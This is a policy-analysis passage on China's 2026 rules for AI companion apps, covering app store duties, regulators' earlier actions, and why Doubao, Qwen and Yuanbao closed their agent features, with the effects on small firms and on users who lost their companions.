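Article 25, which is almost unchanged from the draft, requires app stores and similar distribution platforms to check an app's assessment and filings before listing it, and to keep managing it afterwards. If the app breaks the rules, the store must refuse it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. The agencies don't explain which response fits which breach, so one store could remove an app for an outdated filing while another only attaches a warning.

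App stores can check a provider's filings more easily than its security assessment. They can look up an algorithm filing number in the CAC's public register, but for the Article 22 assessment report they have to rely on what the developer sends.

Article 30 provides penalties only for providers. To punish an app store that never checks anything, regulators would have to use another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law, which sets its own duties for companies that distribute software. Stores still have good reason to be strict, because they lose very little by refusing a small companion app and could face scrutiny from the regulator for listing a dangerous one.

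The best precedent is from July 2023, when an app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps. 解 and 赵 don't name the store, but press reports at the time identified it as Apple's. In its notice, the store advised developers to consult professionals about the deep synthesis rules, so developers had to work out for themselves the full list of documents they needed to get their apps restored.

The parallel is limited because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so an app built on it had little chance of completing the Chinese procedures. A companion app that uses a registered Chinese model can complete them. Removal could still be as fast, since one store removed a whole group of products in a day. Removal mainly stops new downloads. People who already have the app can often keep using it until the provider switches off its servers, so removal protects future users better than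 current ones.

### How regulators acted before the rules

Chinese regulators had already acted against companion apps under older laws. In June 2025 the Shanghai cyberspace office summoned the head of the company behind Zhumengdao, after media reports that characters on the app produced sexual content involving minors. The office told the company to correct the problem immediately.

Zhumengdao kept operating after the interview and began verifying adult users' identities only after the newspaper tests of spring 2026. This is some evidence that an interview achieves little without a follow-up inspection, though the company may have made other changes in the meantime. In the same situation today, officials could hold an interview under Article 29 and would have a specific duty to enforce under Article 14.

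According to 每日经济新闻's *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026), Shanghai's cyberspace office announced on 26 June 2026 that the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had removed more than 14,000 agents, including user-made ones, that broke existing rules. Those removed at the developer MiniMax included tools that undress people in photographs and agents for betting on football. The office also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming rules and pressed companies to verify minors' identities.

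These removals came 19 days before the final rules took effect, so they don't show how regulators use Article 30. They also concerned material that was already illegal. An undressing tool can cause harm without forming a relationship with anyone, so a ban on such tools reveals little about how officials will treat a lawful but manipulative companion.

### What Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao withdrew

*AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026) reports that Tencent acted first, taking Yuanbao's feature for user-made agents offline on 30 June. It reports no reason from the company.

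Doubao announced on 3 July that its agent feature would close on 15 July because of an "adjustment of product functions". It let users view and save their characters and conversations until 15 October, after which it would handle the data under its privacy policy. 钛媒体's *豆包：智能体功能将于7月15日下线* (2026) describes these agents as interactive characters for work, daily life and entertainment, so the feature covered more than companionship.

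Qwen closed its agents in two stages. Human-like and user-made agents were to end on 10 July, and the remaining agent services on 15 July. Qwen cited upgrades and maintenance for the first closure. Users would immediately lose access to their settings and past conversations. *豆包、千问均下线智能体功能* (陶 and 王, 2026) explains that users could export both beforehand if they had version 6.12.9 of the app or later.

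The closures were still incomplete on the afternoon of 15 July. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？新规为AI情感陪伴戴紧箍，豆包、千问切割*, opened Doubao and Qwen that afternoon and could still use the agents they recommended. Doubao no longer let users create new ones, and its agent tab disappeared that evening. Qwen showed a closure notice.

Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) lists virtual romantic partners, re-creations of the dead and chatbots built around any character profile among the suspended features. "Suspended" may wrongly imply that the features will return. The notices, as the press reported them, did not promise to restore them, and Doubao set a date for dealing with the data. Coverage from July can't show whether any of the three platforms restored the feature later.

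杨亮 (2026), in *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用*, reports that Tencent later set 9 November as the closing date for Yuanqi, a separate platform on which people and businesses built agents. Those agents would also stop answering on channels such as WeChat customer service. Tencent cited a "business adjustment". Yuanqi served many purposes unrelated to companionship and closed almost four months after the rules took effect, so its closure is poor evidence of the rules' effect.

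### Whether the filing duty caused the closures

The rules as a whole very likely influenced Doubao and Qwen, since both chose the day the rules took effect. The duty to file an assessment is much less likely to have been the main reason, and neither company mentioned it. ByteDance and Alibaba have large legal departments and already file algorithms and register models, so one more report would hardly have stopped them.

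Reviewing the characters is a more serious problem. Doubao has more than 8 million of them, so spending one minute on each description would take about 133,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 67 people. ByteDance could afford that, but the conversations would still be unchecked. Zhu Keli, the founding director of a Chinese economic research institute, told 程 that platforms could not review all user-made agents in advance and that closing the feature was a prudent way to avoid major compliance risks.

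The company also had commercial reasons to close the feature. 宋 and 温 report that Doubao introduced paid functions in late June, concentrating on office work. A company moving its staff and computing power towards paying customers has less reason to rebuild a feature that earned little, whatever the rules require. The rules may have affected only the timing of a closure that the company already found attractive.

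### Removing dangerous products or discouraging safe ones

Some experts see the closures as a sign that the rules are working as intended. In 崔's article, Sang Jitao connects the withdrawals to the characters' long-term memory and fixed roles. Huang Wenhong calls the rules a guardrail, not a brake, and expects them to drive out low-quality and sexually suggestive agents designed only to attract traffic, and to help compliant agents in education, office work and elderly care.

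Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the closures were mainly due to high compliance costs and uncertain risk. Xue says companies can't tell where continuing emotional interaction begins, because people disagree about what counts as emotional, so they would rather close everything than risk a breach. *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* (吕, 2026) adds that platforms were unsure how to comply because standards for tiered oversight were missing.

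None of these experts speaks for the companies, so the services the companies kept are better evidence of their motives than anyone's comments. ByteDance closed the whole feature on Doubao, including agents for work, and sent users to Maoxiang, where adults could still create companions. 吕 notes that ByteDance's development platform, Coze, also still allowed human-like agents. If danger had decided the matter, ByteDance would have done almost the reverse, removing the romantic characters and keeping the writing assistants. Some users objected that moving characters elsewhere solved nothing.

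The move has some safety value. Zhu describes it as isolating risk, and expects companies to put emotional services into separate apps with their own reviewers and protection for minors. Someone who opens Doubao to translate a letter no longer comes across a virtual boyfriend there. But a person who already depends on one can find another in the same company's companion app within minutes.

The closures at the large platforms therefore look more like a response to cost and uncertainty than a selective removal of dangerous products. A copywriting agent without memory or a personality could clearly have been made safe. But nobody has shown how to make millions of romantic characters written by strangers safe, and closing them may have been the responsible choice. A published grading method, or an official list of examples on either side of the line, would have saved more of the harmless agents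 with little added risk.

The rules had not removed all the plainly dangerous products. The companion app 喵呜小手机 was still offering sexualised characters after 15 July. Strict rules can drive out cautious companies first, because they have the most to lose, and leave the market to people who hope nobody will check.

### Small companies

Zhu expects the rules to eliminate small and medium-sized companies that have weak risk controls and care only about profit. Some of them will deserve it, but a small company can also have weak controls because it has few employees. If a company has five employees, and the assessment and new safeguards occupy three of them for two months, it spends 60% of its working time on compliance during that period. The same work would take up a very small share of ByteDance's staff time.

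A small provider's companion is often its only product, so the provider can't turn to office tools as Doubao did. Xue expects companies that can meet the requirements to enter the business and the others to wait, and thinks the effect on AI agents in general will be limited because they have many other uses. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a developer that makes only companions.

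Providers that stay could benefit. When three large free services leave the market, an independent app with its paperwork in order might gain many of their users. Testing these predictions would require counting the companion apps that opened and closed before and after July, and separating those that failed over compliance from the many that would have failed anyway.

### Users who lost their companions

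Some users grieved at the news. *China wrestling with AI limits as tech gets more human-like* (2026), a summary of a Straits Times report, describes a woman in Tianjin who wrote a memorial post for her "AI husband", a character she had built on Doubao. For two years she had told it about her days, and it had praised her for working hard. She knew it was only code but said it had given her the greatest emotional support. Others told 吕 or wrote online that the platforms should have offered a paid version or checked identities to keep children out.

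Posts like these come from the people who cared most, so we can't use them to estimate how many users suffered or for how long. But they show that a saved conversation is a poor substitute for the agent, because users can't get a reply from a transcript. In its notice, Doubao offered users the chance to create new agents on Maoxiang but did not promise to transfer the old memories.

Paying users had more ordinary complaints. 程 found 344 complaints about AI agents on a consumer platform on 15 July. One person had bought an "AI girlfriend" membership with unlimited chat, then had to pay for a higher level to get it. Another, who claimed to be a minor, had paid for a custom companion on an unnamed app and found its romantic roles restricted without notice, with no customer service to contact. If that user really was under 18, Article 14 requires the restriction, but the lack of notice and of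 anyone to contact about the payment would still be failures.

It is hard to say whether losing a companion leaves people better or worse off. Beijing Review mentions a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users, which found that companions can ease loneliness but that long-term use is associated with more anxiety and depression. Anxious people may use companions for longer, so the link doesn't show that companions caused the harm or that suddenly taking one away would help. *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should explore how to support people who seek comfort from AI, as well as dealing with its misuse.

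The final rules include little on how to end a user's relationship with an AI character. Article 20 requires providers to give notice before a service stops but sets no minimum period. Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice, and Qwen gave users of human-like agents about six. Article 10 may be more useful, because it requires providers to set safety requirements for every stage of a service, including its termination. A careful provider could read that as a duty to plan the last weeks by ending subscription sales, warning users several times, keeping the crisis response running until the end, and watching for people who talk about harming themselves once the character is gone.
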